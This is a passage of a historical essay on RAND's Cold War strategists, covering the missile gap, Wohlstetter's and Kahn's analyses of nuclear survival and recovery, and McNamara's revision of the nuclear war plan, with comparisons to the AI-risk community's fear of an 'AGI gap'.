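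The surviving figures support the outline of his account but show how far the agencies disagreed. The forecasts for 1960 come from the Arms Control Association, and those for later years from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Forecast made in | For | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | | 100 | 500 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
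| 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 |

Ellsberg's "several hundred" is close to the Air Force's view and well above the CIA's. Secondary accounts also differ from the documents. The Arms Control Association says the CIA predicted 100 missiles for mid-1961, while the documents give 150, though the CIA may have changed its forecast during 1960.

The correction took more than a year. The first successful CORONA spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing in February 1961 that there was no gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the row that followed, in which a Republican newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

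The four missiles were discovered after the National Intelligence Estimate of 7 June 1961, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), though some accounts date the discovery to that estimate. According to the military writer John D. Gresham, the agencies still believed in June that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 ICBMs. In a paper written that month on the evidence, the CIA (1961) was still sorting possible missile sites into "suitable regions" and "suspected areas".

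In the next estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *September 1961* list of documents dates the estimate to 21 September. The new range was still above Ellsberg's figure of four, presumably because the agencies allowed for sites they had not found. The United States was ahead by between 1.6 and 4 to one on the agencies' figures, and by ten to one on Ellsberg's. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

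In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced the American advantage in a speech. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy had edited it line by line. Ellsberg, who had contributed to the speech, later thought it might have humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history nine days after the speech, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke.

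### Who got it wrong

The Air Force had the highest forecasts throughout and the most to gain from them, because it would operate most of the missiles bought in response. Its intelligence officers held that a very large number of Soviet sites were in service or under construction, according to a recollection declassified by the Department of Defense. Power pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the Air Force eventually received.

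The army and navy were much closer to the truth, though they had their own reason for scepticism, since a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget. Their forecast of 50 was still twelve times too high, and it was enough to frighten a president. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that compared the forecasts concluded that even the smallest programme could devastate the main American cities sometime in 1961.

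The CIA had very few sources inside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. US intelligence agencies made things worse by forecasting what the Soviets *could* build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, finally told Congress that he now had an estimate of what they probably would build.

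Kennedy used the alarming numbers although the government had told him otherwise. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing that covered the missile gap midway through the 1960 campaign. The CIA's forecasts were also far too high at the time, so he may have sincerely believed in some gap.

None of these people worked at RAND, so its civilians did not invent the missile gap.

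### What RAND added and left untested

In May 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated for RAND that the ICBMs the Soviet Union would probably have in 1962 might destroy more than 97 per cent of SAC's bombers on ground alert and more than 90 per cent of its missiles. They took the Soviet numbers from intelligence forecasts. They recommended at least doubling the Atlas force, putting about 400 bombers and missiles in shelters, and keeping some B-52s in the air. They estimated that these measures would cost an extra $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, that perhaps 80 per cent of the force would then survive, and that the Soviets would need about ten times as many missiles to do the same damage.

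Wohlstetter and Rowen knew the estimates were uncertain and complained that intelligence officers gave single numbers or narrow ranges. But in nearly all the alternatives they tested, the Soviet Union was stronger than estimated. They considered a larger missile force, better air defences, missile defences by 1962 or 1963, and the evacuation of Soviet cities. They did not ask what SAC would need if the Soviets built only a handful of missiles.

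Wohlstetter and Rowen considered Soviet intentions but set them aside. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet military who had worked at RAND, had argued that Soviet doctrine ruled out a preventive war. Wohlstetter and Rowen called this kind of argument circular, because Soviet writers rejected such a war as reckless on the assumption that America would retaliate. Their writings therefore could not show what Soviet leaders would do if America *could not* retaliate. In a footnote, Wohlstetter and Rowen put the sections on enemy intentions in the National Intelligence Estimates in the same class as Garthoff's book. They thus discounted the intelligence agencies' judgement of what the missiles were for, although they had accepted the agencies' missile numbers.

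The charge of circularity is logically fair, but it did not justify leaving intentions out, because a government's intentions also affect how many missiles it builds. Ellsberg saw this once he had the new figures. If Soviet leaders had wanted to disarm the United States with missiles, the years from 1959 to 1962 were their only chance, and they had not made the effort. He concluded that the whole picture of a Soviet Union bent on conquest like Hitler's was in doubt. That goes a little too far, since the first Soviet ICBM was huge and clumsy, and Soviet leaders had good reason to wait for a better one. Still, the low number was evidence about Soviet aims, and analysts who treated aims as irrelevant would not have looked for it.

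Wohlstetter disliked the phrase "missile gap". In comments on Kennedy's speeches from about 1960, which a Department of Defense institute later published, he objected that it compared forces before an attack, not after one. He also objected that "gap" suggested solid ground on the far side, whereas he expected deterrence to need constant work. But he agreed with Kennedy that the country should spend several billion dollars more a year. Although his argument was better than the politicians', he shared their mistaken belief that the Soviet missile force was growing faster.

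When *Air Force* magazine (now *Air & Space Forces Magazine*) presented Wohlstetter's article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in February 1959, the editors concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming". Wohlstetter had warned that merely piling up weapons was a poor way to deter.

### Protected forces after the correction

Four missiles could have hit at most four of SAC's dozens of bases, so the danger that Wohlstetter and Rowen forecast for 1962 did not exist. Much of their advice was still good. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs, and the United States had missiles in underground silos and on submarines at sea. Silos and submarines take years to build, and they give a government less reason to fire during a false alarm, however many missiles the enemy has.

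The criticism of Thor and Jupiter also did not depend on a missile gap. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs but reported that the new evidence strongly supported their figures for medium-range missiles, which threatened bases in Europe.

The emergency measures look worse. The Air Force retired its last Atlas in 1965, so a doubled force would have had a short life, though Wohlstetter and Rowen had said that this should not deter anyone. Keeping armed bombers in the air was dangerous as well as expensive. In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. RAND shares responsibility for airborne alert with the Air Force, which also wanted it.

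RAND also deserves some credit for the correction. In November 1957, two of its researchers, Merton Davies and Amrom Katz, had proposed a satellite that would send its film back to earth, much as CORONA did. Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked Katz in their 1959 report and urged the Air Force to put far more effort into reconnaissance to find Soviet missiles. The satellites later showed that there were hardly any.

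### Ellsberg's RAND and the AI-risk community

Ellsberg remembered RAND as the cleverest group he had ever met. At his first meeting, where he was the youngest person and took notes, he ventured an opinion, and Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted, because he had not found that kind of talk in academic life since he and his fellow undergraduates had spoken to each other that way. The building's lights stayed on all night, and at lunch people talked only about work. After dinner at parties, the men discussed secrets at the table while their wives, who had no clearances, sat in another room. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president. He told a former professor that he would have done the job without pay.

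He later wrote that his clearances had misled him. Because he could read the secret estimates, he felt that he knew what was really going on, and he spent years on what he came to see as the wrong problem. He wrote this long after he had turned against nuclear weapons, which may have affected his memory of the mood, but the 1959 report confirms the substance of his account.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the 2022 essay comparing RAND with the AI-risk community, found much of this familiar, including the high starting salaries for some, the mostly male company and the sense of a secret insight. He fears an "AGI gap", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He imagines that people who have spent years warning against a race become convinced that a reckless rival, most likely China, has at least a 10 per cent chance of building AGI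 first. They then support an American crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at 0.4 per cent of national income would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival is not racing, they will have brought the dangers of AGI forward unnecessarily.

RAND's mistake had three causes. It took its figures from agencies that included its own client, which benefited from high estimates. Because of secrecy, most outsiders could not check those figures. RAND's analysts then tested their plans mainly against a stronger enemy. The long hours and rude seminars did not cause the mistake, and a community with both could still reach the right conclusions.

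Secrecy is less of a problem for AI-risk strategists who publish their work than it was for RAND, since anyone can attack their assumptions. But they are worse placed than RAND if their picture of a rival comes from classified briefings or from an AI company that benefits from the belief that it is in a race. Outsiders can test a rival's released models, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, but a secret government project would be much harder to see. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power go and what governments spend. These are sensible substitutes for satellite photographs, though the absence of such signs would be weaker evidence than a photograph showing no missiles at a suspected site.

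Belfield also thinks it plausible that the experts' advocacy brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. For development, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the dates. A committee under John von Neumann had urged a crash programme in 1954, after scientists learned to make hydrogen bombs lighter, and Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest priority in 1955. The first Atlas test flight failed, but it took place before the first successful Soviet ICBM test and before Sputnik. Atlas entered service in September 1959, less than two years after the Gaither report. Without the missile gap it might have entered service a little later, but hardly as late as 1964. Experts did speed up the ICBM, but the most influential were those on von Neumann's committee, who acted before the missile gap and in response to lighter bombs.

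Belfield bases his figure of five years on the date when the Soviets began their own build-up, which assumes that the United States would otherwise have waited for them. His claim is more believable when applied to the size of the force. Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes soon after taking office, and fear of a gap had made that politically easy. Yet in late 1958 Wohlstetter complained that Sputnik had led to only a "slight" increase in planned production. Faster production also did some good, because Polaris and Minuteman were much harder to destroy than the bombers and early missiles they replaced.

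The government also kept enlarging the Minuteman force after September 1961, by which time it knew the missile gap did not exist, and stopped at 1,000 missiles. Work on the atomic bomb had similarly continued during the war after the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. He resigned, and was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason.

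## Herman Kahn's calculations of survival in a nuclear war

Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted to protect bombers and missiles to prevent a war, while their colleague Herman Kahn asked what would be left of the United States after one. Kahn had a showman's timing and told many grim jokes. He turned about twelve hours of lectures at Princeton in 1959 into a book, *On Thermonuclear War*. Albert Wohlstetter read a draft and advised him to burn it. Kahn published the book in 1960, and it ran to more than 600 pages and sold 30,000 copies.

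In one chapter, Kahn asks "Will the survivors envy the dead?" and answers no. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, he wrote that if the country prepared, a war "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors". Many eminent people disagreed. In June 1959 Kahn told a congressional subcommittee about a statement by 52 Nobel laureates warning that nations unwilling to renounce force would cease to exist. According to the hearing record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959), he thought the statement extreme and wished that experts had debated it before it reached the headlines.

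### Seven sizes of disaster

Kahn called his best-known table "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". The last column here is an addition.

| Dead | Years to economic recovery | Dead per year of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 2.0 million |
| 5 million | 2 | 2.5 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 2.0 million |
| 20 million | 10 | 2.0 million |
| 40 million | 20 | 2.0 million |
| 80 million | 50 | 1.6 million |
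| 160 million | 100 | 1.6 million |

Kahn wanted readers to compare the rows of the table. Reducing deaths from 40 million to 20 million would be an enormous achievement, but people who regard both outcomes as the end of the world will not try to do it. A sympathetic summary from the Hoover Institution gives his message as "disasters come in very different sizes". He was right, but this argument depends only on the number of dead.

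The recovery times are a much bolder claim. They follow a rule of thumb of about one year for every two million dead, and a little more in the worst wars. Separate studies of the seven wars would probably not have produced such a regular pattern. In the last row, only about 20 million Americans survive, and Kahn forecast how long they and their great-grandchildren would take to rebuild.

John Wohlstetter's (2010) collection of extracts, *Herman Kahn*, includes Kahn's defence of his use of numbers. Kahn thought people were right to distrust calculations, but he held that arguments without numbers were no less misleading, and that only numbers could convey even a hunch accurately. He had used "could", "might" and "about" throughout the text as a warning, but readers remembered his tables, which had no room for those words.

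### Where the years came from

Kahn had led a study that RAND funded with its own money. According to RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), it did the study because shelters and similar measures might help the country survive a war and also give it more freedom of action in peacetime foreign policy. About 20 specialists worked on the study for an average of four months and concluded that the economy could recover to half its pre-war level within a year and fully within 5 to 15 years.

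The team divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of smaller cities, towns and farmland. Well over 100 million people lived in the B country. The team calculated that even if the A country vanished, the B country could probably rebuild it in about ten years. But Kahn told the subcommittee, "We have no faith in that calculation." He said nobody knew how to make it, and that it might be too hopeful or too gloomy.

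He had looked at three kinds of damage, one at a time:

- If fallout covered the country but did no other harm, people who had prepared could cope with it.
- If everyone left the big cities and bombs then levelled them, the country could rebuild them in ten years.
- If a third of the population died and nothing else happened, the others would bury their dead, mourn and carry on.

RAND had never examined what would happen if all three came together, as they would in a war. The people rebuilding the cities would have lost a third of their fellow workers and would have to spend weeks in shelters. Kahn believed, "moderately strongly", that such combinations would not be crucial in an attack of the size the subcommittee was studying, but he was certain that they would matter in a larger one. A newspaper report from that month, Papers Past's *Effect Of Atomic Warfare*, gives the size of the subcommittee's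 attack as 260 weapons on 224 targets.

Recovery also depended on what people would accept. Kahn suggested grading food by how much strontium-90 it contained, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. Each grade could be ten times as contaminated as the one above it. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food, and the most contaminated would go to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before they got bone cancer. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked him how much more the second grade would cost than the third. Kahn guessed 5 or 10 cents a quart, but the official thought it would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that if people refused such food, the country would not recover quickly.

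Kahn also acknowledged that before bomb tests showed how much strontium passed from grass to cows to milk, scientists would probably have guessed about ten times too high. A cautious planner would have added another factor of ten and advised the country to give up farming. "We were just lucky, so to speak," Kahn said. If one measurement could make a hopeless forecast tolerable, the forecast could become hopeless again because of some quantity that nobody had measured.

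### Shelters and credible threats

In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed a modest programme costing about $500 million. The version he gave Congress allotted $150 million to finding, labelling and stocking existing buildings that could shield people from fallout, $100 million to radiation meters, and much of the rest to research. He opposed starting a $25 billion shelter programme until that research was done.

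He estimated that cheap measures might save 20 to 50 million lives in a war. Suppose he was ten times too optimistic and the true figure was 2 million, and suppose the chance of war was only 1 in 100. The programme would then cost

$500 million / (0.01 × 2 million) = $25,000

for each life it could expect to save. That is still a reasonable price, so the case for cheap shelters did not need accurate recovery times. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mainly to mark and stock shelters in existing buildings. This was close to the cheapest part of Kahn's plan, although the Gaither committee and others had also campaigned for shelters.

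Kahn's second reason for wanting civil defence, that it would strengthen a country's bargaining position, is harder to accept. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) distinguished three things a country might want to deter: a direct attack on itself, an extreme provocation such as an invasion of Western Europe, and smaller provocations. As Schelling had seen over West Berlin, few people believe a suicidal threat, so it would do little to protect Europe. Kahn compared this position to signing a nonaggression treaty with almost 200 million Americans as hostages. A country that could move its people to safety within a day would bargain from a much stronger position.

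But a rival who sees a government evacuate its cities may well conclude that an attack is coming. In Schelling's terms, evacuation raises the rival's estimate of p, the chance of being struck. Kahn recognized this problem and answered that the United States would need better-protected forces before it tried evacuation. His answer to the possibility that his own estimates were wrong was weaker. A mistake about shelters would waste some money, but a president who relied on a mistaken forecast of survival might fight a war he would otherwise have avoided.

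Kahn also suggested a threat that would kill nobody. If the Soviet Union took Berlin and humiliated the United States, Congress could double the defence budget to about $100 billion a year, and the European allies would rearm too. Communist aggression in Korea had set off a similar build-up. Soviet leaders could believe this threat, and they would lose far more from the build-up than they had gained in Berlin.

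### The Doomsday Machine

The most notorious device in the book is the Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to enough hydrogen bombs to destroy all human life. It would set them off automatically if, for example, several nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. A Doomsday Machine might do well on the first five, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone.

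Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to argue against people who thought the best deterrent was the most terrible and automatic one. One of his two variations would respond to a published list of lesser provocations as well as to a nuclear attack. The other, the "Homicide Pact Machine", would respond only to a direct nuclear attack, and he thought it uncomfortably close to what some serious people wanted. Stanley Kubrick borrowed the Doomsday Machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union has one but has not told anyone about it.

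This argument shows Kahn at his best because it does not depend on any estimate of casualties or recovery, and a reader can check every step. It also applies to milder policies. A government that promises to destroy the enemy's society whatever happens has to consider what it would do if the promise failed to deter.

### Fire

Four days before Kahn testified, the physicist Frank Shelton, technical director of the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency, told the same subcommittee how far the effects of a bomb would reach.

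| Effect | 1 megaton | 10 megatons |
|---|---|---|
| Brick apartment houses collapse | 3 miles (28 square miles) | 7 miles (150 square miles) |
| Light kindling catches fire | 9 miles (250 square miles) | 25 miles (about 2,000 square miles) |

Fires could therefore start over an area 9 to 13 times as large as the area of collapse, but they would not necessarily spread. In a 1953 test in Nevada, three miniature wooden houses received the same heat from a nuclear explosion. One with weathered boards and a yard full of rubbish burned to the ground. Another with weathered boards but a clean yard burst into flame after 15 minutes, while a well-painted one was only scorched. Shelton also described the firestorm at Hiroshima, which burned for about six hours and drew in winds of 30 to 40 miles an hour.

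Kahn's programme included money for controlling fires. But he called the evidence the subcommittee had heard on large fires "a little premature", since it probably applied to a war five or ten years later. His calculation for the A country already assumed that the largest cities had been destroyed, so more fire in their centres would change little. Fires would matter more in the suburbs and small towns of the B country, and most of all to people in shelters. Anyone estimating in 1960 what shelters could do could have known that many people in Hamburg's basement shelters had died from heat and carbon monoxide during the 1943 firestorm.

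The military's planners made a similar omission for much longer. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, shows in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American planners calculated damage from blast but left out damage from fire. They said fire was too unpredictable because it depended on the weather and on what was there to burn. Eden argues that fire seemed unpredictable partly because the military had put its money and expertise into studying blast, a habit inherited from bombing factories in the Second World War. Engineers later developed methods for predicting fire damage, but the planners still did not adopt them.

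When a planner wants to be sure of destroying a target, leaving out fire is a cautious mistake that mainly leads him to ask for too many bombs. Kahn could not safely adopt this habit, because it would make his estimates of how many of his own people would survive too hopeful.

### Smoke

Kahn's study did not consider how smoke from the fires would affect the weather. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil could block much of the sunlight. The next year a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan forecast a "nuclear winter". Other scientists soon found milder effects, but since 2007 newer climate models have again shown severe cooling lasting years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists still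 disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

Smoke is a worse problem for Kahn's method than fire is. His division of the United States into A and B countries treats American recovery as a matter of what the enemy does to America. But the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union in 1960, so much of the smoke would probably have come from Soviet cities that American bombs had set alight, and it could have destroyed harvests in the B country.

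Nobody in 1960 could have properly calculated how a nuclear war would affect the climate, because the computers and climate models did not exist. But people could still have asked the question, because they knew that volcanic eruptions cooled the earth. New England had summer frosts in 1816 after Tambora erupted in Indonesia. In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. By January 1964 a series of reports there, Ayres's *Special Aspects of Environment Resulting from Various Kinds of Nuclear Wars*, included an annex on the effects of a nuclear war on the weather. Kahn's colleagues had therefore raised the subject within four years of his book, about two decades before anyone spoke of nuclear winter.

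### Whether the survivors could organise

Kahn rejected the idea that a society, like a body, dies when it loses one vital organ. He pointed out that before the First World War many experts had wrongly thought that countries depended too much on trade to fight for long without it. Like Albert Wohlstetter, he also cited the Soviet recovery from the Second World War, saying that the country had lost a third of its wealth and rebuilt in six years.

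Soviet recovery is good evidence that a country can replace buildings. But the Soviet ministries, railways and police had kept working throughout the war, and the state had moved factories beyond the reach of the German army. A nuclear attack on the largest American cities would destroy much of the government, the banks and the head offices. At a later conference on the effects of nuclear war, a speaker named Ayres (probably Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute) thought that Europe and Japan might have needed ten years to recover without American help. The transcript is in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human rights group.

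Ayres agreed with Kahn that about half of productive capacity might survive. He nevertheless expected actual output in the first year to be only 15 to 20 per cent of the pre-war level, because a factory is little use without power, parts and customers. If output in the first year is a share s of the old level and then grows at a rate g, it returns to that level after

1 + ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g) years.

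Kahn's range of 5 to 15 years for recovery from one half implies growth of about 19 per cent a year at best and 5 per cent at worst. At the same rates, recovery would take about 10 to 34 years from 20 per cent, and 12 to nearly 40 years from 15 per cent. Even these estimates assume that growth begins at once.

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, concluded that the effects that cannot be calculated are at least as important as those that analysts try to calculate. Its chapter on a large Soviet attack (online at Atomic Archive) partly supports Kahn, since it found that a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable conditions. But the survivors would be disproportionately rural and would lack some important industrial skills, and they would have to restart production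 before their stocks ran out. If they failed, the economy could keep shrinking and recovery might not begin at all.

Official planners had not solved this problem either. According to another government paper on the Atomic Archive site, the agencies' calculations covered deaths and damaged targets, but the questions about recovery had not even been "properly formulated for analysis". RAND had at least asked how the country would look ten years after a war. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* examines each kind of damage separately, as Kahn had, and warns that the different kinds might combine to produce new hazards.

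President Eisenhower, a career soldier, had seen the difficulty before Kahn's study began. In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a secret briefing on a Soviet attack. It forecast almost complete economic collapse, the loss of most of the federal government, and 65 per cent of the population needing medical care, which most of them could not get. He thought the survivors would be digging themselves out of the ashes and starting again. He had no model of recovery, but he had run very large organisations in wartime, and he paid attention to who would be left to run the country.

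Underestimating the damage also affects how many weapons strategists think a country needs. According to a Cato Institute paper, strategists greatly understated what nuclear war would do to an industrial society, and may therefore have exaggerated the number of weapons that must survive a first strike. If Kahn was too optimistic about recovery, Albert Wohlstetter probably overestimated the risk that forty surviving bombs would fail to deter.

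### Newman's review and Kahn's defence

The mathematician James Newman, reviewing the book for *Scientific American* in 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed. Kahn offered the magazine a reply, but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, answered that he preferred to think about the thinkable. Four years later, a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* still compared Kahn to Dr. Strangelove and Dr. No, but put part of the blame for the horror on "our own political ineptitude".

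Kahn took the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), from this quarrel. He began it with the trade in girls for prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people would not discuss it. A nuclear war could start by accident or through a leader's miscalculation whether or not anyone had studied it. Late in his life, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, he held that it was immoral for a government to rely on deterrence with no plan for its failure. He also supported a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Some AI-risk strategists now appeal to his example.

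The argument that there is a duty to study nuclear war is a good answer to Newman, who mostly attacked the tone and the subject. But such a duty is no reason to believe that a country could recover within ten years from 20 million deaths. A study that makes a war look bearable may also make a government readier to risk one. Kahn himself said that civil defence would make a strong foreign policy "more rational".

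Other critics came closer to identifying the weaknesses in Kahn's argument. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, criticized Kahn for describing many ways a war might go without giving reasons to think any of them likely, and then asking the country to prepare for all of them. Shuttleworth, in *New Left Review*, accepted that a war confined to military targets was possible in theory, but thought sparing civilians would take immense effort. He noted that Kahn's belief in controlled wars had become orthodoxy among Western strategists. That should have worried Kahn, because he had told Congress that his team's figures might well change with further study.

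Kahn limited his claims more carefully than his reputation suggests. He said that a war in 1975 or 2000 might be almost as bad as the laureates feared, and that nobody knew whether the country could survive one 30 years ahead. He may have been roughly right about the direct damage from a war in about 1960, since the Soviet Union had few missiles then. He described his budget figures in a footnote to his statement as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He wrote that he would defend them as a citizen, but that as an analyst he had to admit the documentation was incomplete, a caveat his recovery table also needed.

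Because Kahn published his work, others could use it against him. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought Kahn had shown conclusively why nobody should fight a nuclear war, and the socialist Norman Thomas recommended the book to supporters of disarmament. Kahn had told the subcommittee that he would have liked to keep the early technical argument among about 10,000 experts, though he accepted that this was neither possible nor really desirable. The military's damage models had a much smaller audience, and they omitted fire damage for decades.

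## Civilian strategists in government: nuclear war plans and Vietnam, 1961–1968

Very few civilians had read the military's nuclear war plans when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came from the Ford Motor Company and knew little about nuclear weapons, so he brought in analysts from RAND. These analysts could read the plans and draft orders to change them. A few years later, some of the analysts and their friends also advised on how to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South.

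### McNamara's analysts

| Name | Position under McNamara |
|---|---|
| Charles Hitch | Comptroller, in charge of the defence budget, 1961–65 |
| Alain Enthoven | Ran systems analysis under Hitch, then as an assistant secretary from 1965 |
| Henry Rowen | Deputy to Paul Nitze in International Security Affairs, the Pentagon's foreign policy office |
| William Kaufmann | Part-time adviser and speechwriter while teaching at MIT |
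| Daniel Ellsberg | Consultant from RAND, then a full-time Pentagon official from 1964 |

McNamara said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had hired these civilian strategists because they were extremely bright, not because they had been at RAND. Journalists called them the "Whiz Kids".

Hitch's main reform was programme budgeting. Each service had drawn up its own budget, mostly one year at a time, under headings such as pay, procurement and construction. A defence secretary could see what the Navy spent on pay but not what the country spent on deterring a Soviet attack. Hitch grouped spending by purpose and projected it five years ahead. The Navy's Polaris submarines now appeared on the same list as the Air Force's bombers and Minuteman missiles, and Enthoven's staff could ask which would add a surviving warhead most cheaply. Brodie had recommended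 much the same comparison in 1949, for battleships and anti-aircraft guns.

Many officers hated the civilian strategists' role in government. General Thomas White, the recently retired Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 about "tree-full-of-owls" intellectuals who lacked the experience to face the enemy.

The method could show which missile was the better buy, but not how an ally would react to a cancellation. In late 1962 McNamara cancelled Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile, because it was expensive and kept failing its tests. Britain had planned its nuclear force around Skybolt, and the cancellation caused a crisis between the two governments that lasted until Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead.

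### The plan they inherited

In 1960 a staff made up mainly of Strategic Air Command officers, under General Thomas Power, wrote the first nuclear war plan to cover all the services, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62). A combined plan made sense because commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had been preparing separate strikes, sometimes on the same targets.

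Kennedy was briefed on the nuclear war plan on 13 September 1961. According to the text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners had reduced more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, which could be covered by 1,060 aiming points. With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch about 1,000 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With at least 14 hours to prepare, it could launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. The plan had 14 "options", but they differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare, and the briefer told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

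Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million dead in China and 2.3 million in Poland. In the spring of 1961, Ellsberg drafted a question about casualties for the White House to send to the Joint Chiefs. He remembered the answer as higher, with 275 million people dead at once in the Soviet Union and China, and 325 million within six months.

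Much of the excess came from the planners' demand for certainty. Suppose each weapon has an even chance of reaching its target. The chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is

1 − (1/2)^n.

| Weapons assigned to one target | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 75 per cent |
| 3 | 87.5 per cent |
| 5 | 97 per cent |

The Joint Chiefs required at least a 75 per cent chance that a weapon would reach each target. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, found in declassified histories that the planners averaged 85 per cent. For the 200 most important aiming points, they seem to have wanted as much as 97 per cent, according to evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that Unredacted cites. If each weapon has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the target, a 75 per cent chance takes two weapons and a 97 per cent chance takes five, all of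 which explode on the same target if they all work.

Military men and Eisenhower's advisers had noticed this before McNamara's civilians arrived. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), then top secret, records that Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, criticised the damage requirements before the plan took effect. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific also thought the plan would cause too much death and destruction. They wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have reduced the number of weapons needed. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese in a war China might have no part in. Admiral Roy Johnson, who became Power's deputy, later said that SAC's people "want to kill, overkill, overkill" because it justified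 more forces and a larger budget.

The civilians cannot claim to have discovered the problem, but they had a defence secretary who was willing to do something about it.

### Five ways to fight

In May 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum that Ellsberg had drafted. Gilpatric asked for plans that would let a president hold some weapons in reserve, spare cities and centres of government, or leave a country such as China out of the attack. Nitze's staff also pushed hard for a new written statement of national security policy, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*.

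The commanders agreed that more choice was desirable but warned against planning what their forces could not yet do. According to the September briefing, about 800 of the aiming points were military targets, and many of these were near cities. With so much fallout, Soviet leaders might not be able to tell a limited attack from a total one, even if Washington told them which it was. Most of the bombers and missiles a president held back might not survive to be used later. An attack on the United States would also disrupt its communications so badly that orders would have to be simple.

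These were good objections about practical matters the officers knew best. But they did not justify having only one plan, since a war could begin with an accident or a small attack, and a president would then want an option short of a full attack.

Power did not want new instructions. In July 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that if none came by August, he could proceed with the old ones. In August he learned that the Navy had tested SIOP-62 in a war game with help from civilian organisations. He complained that this might have compromised the plan, stopped his own staff's hand-played games and had the records destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans, so although outsiders had gained influence over the plans' aims, they lost a chance to check whether the plans would work.

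The new instructions arrived on 30 October. They divided the targets into three groups and gave the president five options, which became SIOP-63:

| Option | When the United States attacks | What it attacks | What it spares at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces | Other military targets and cities |
| 2 | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities | Cities |
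| 3 | On warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear forces | Other military targets and cities |
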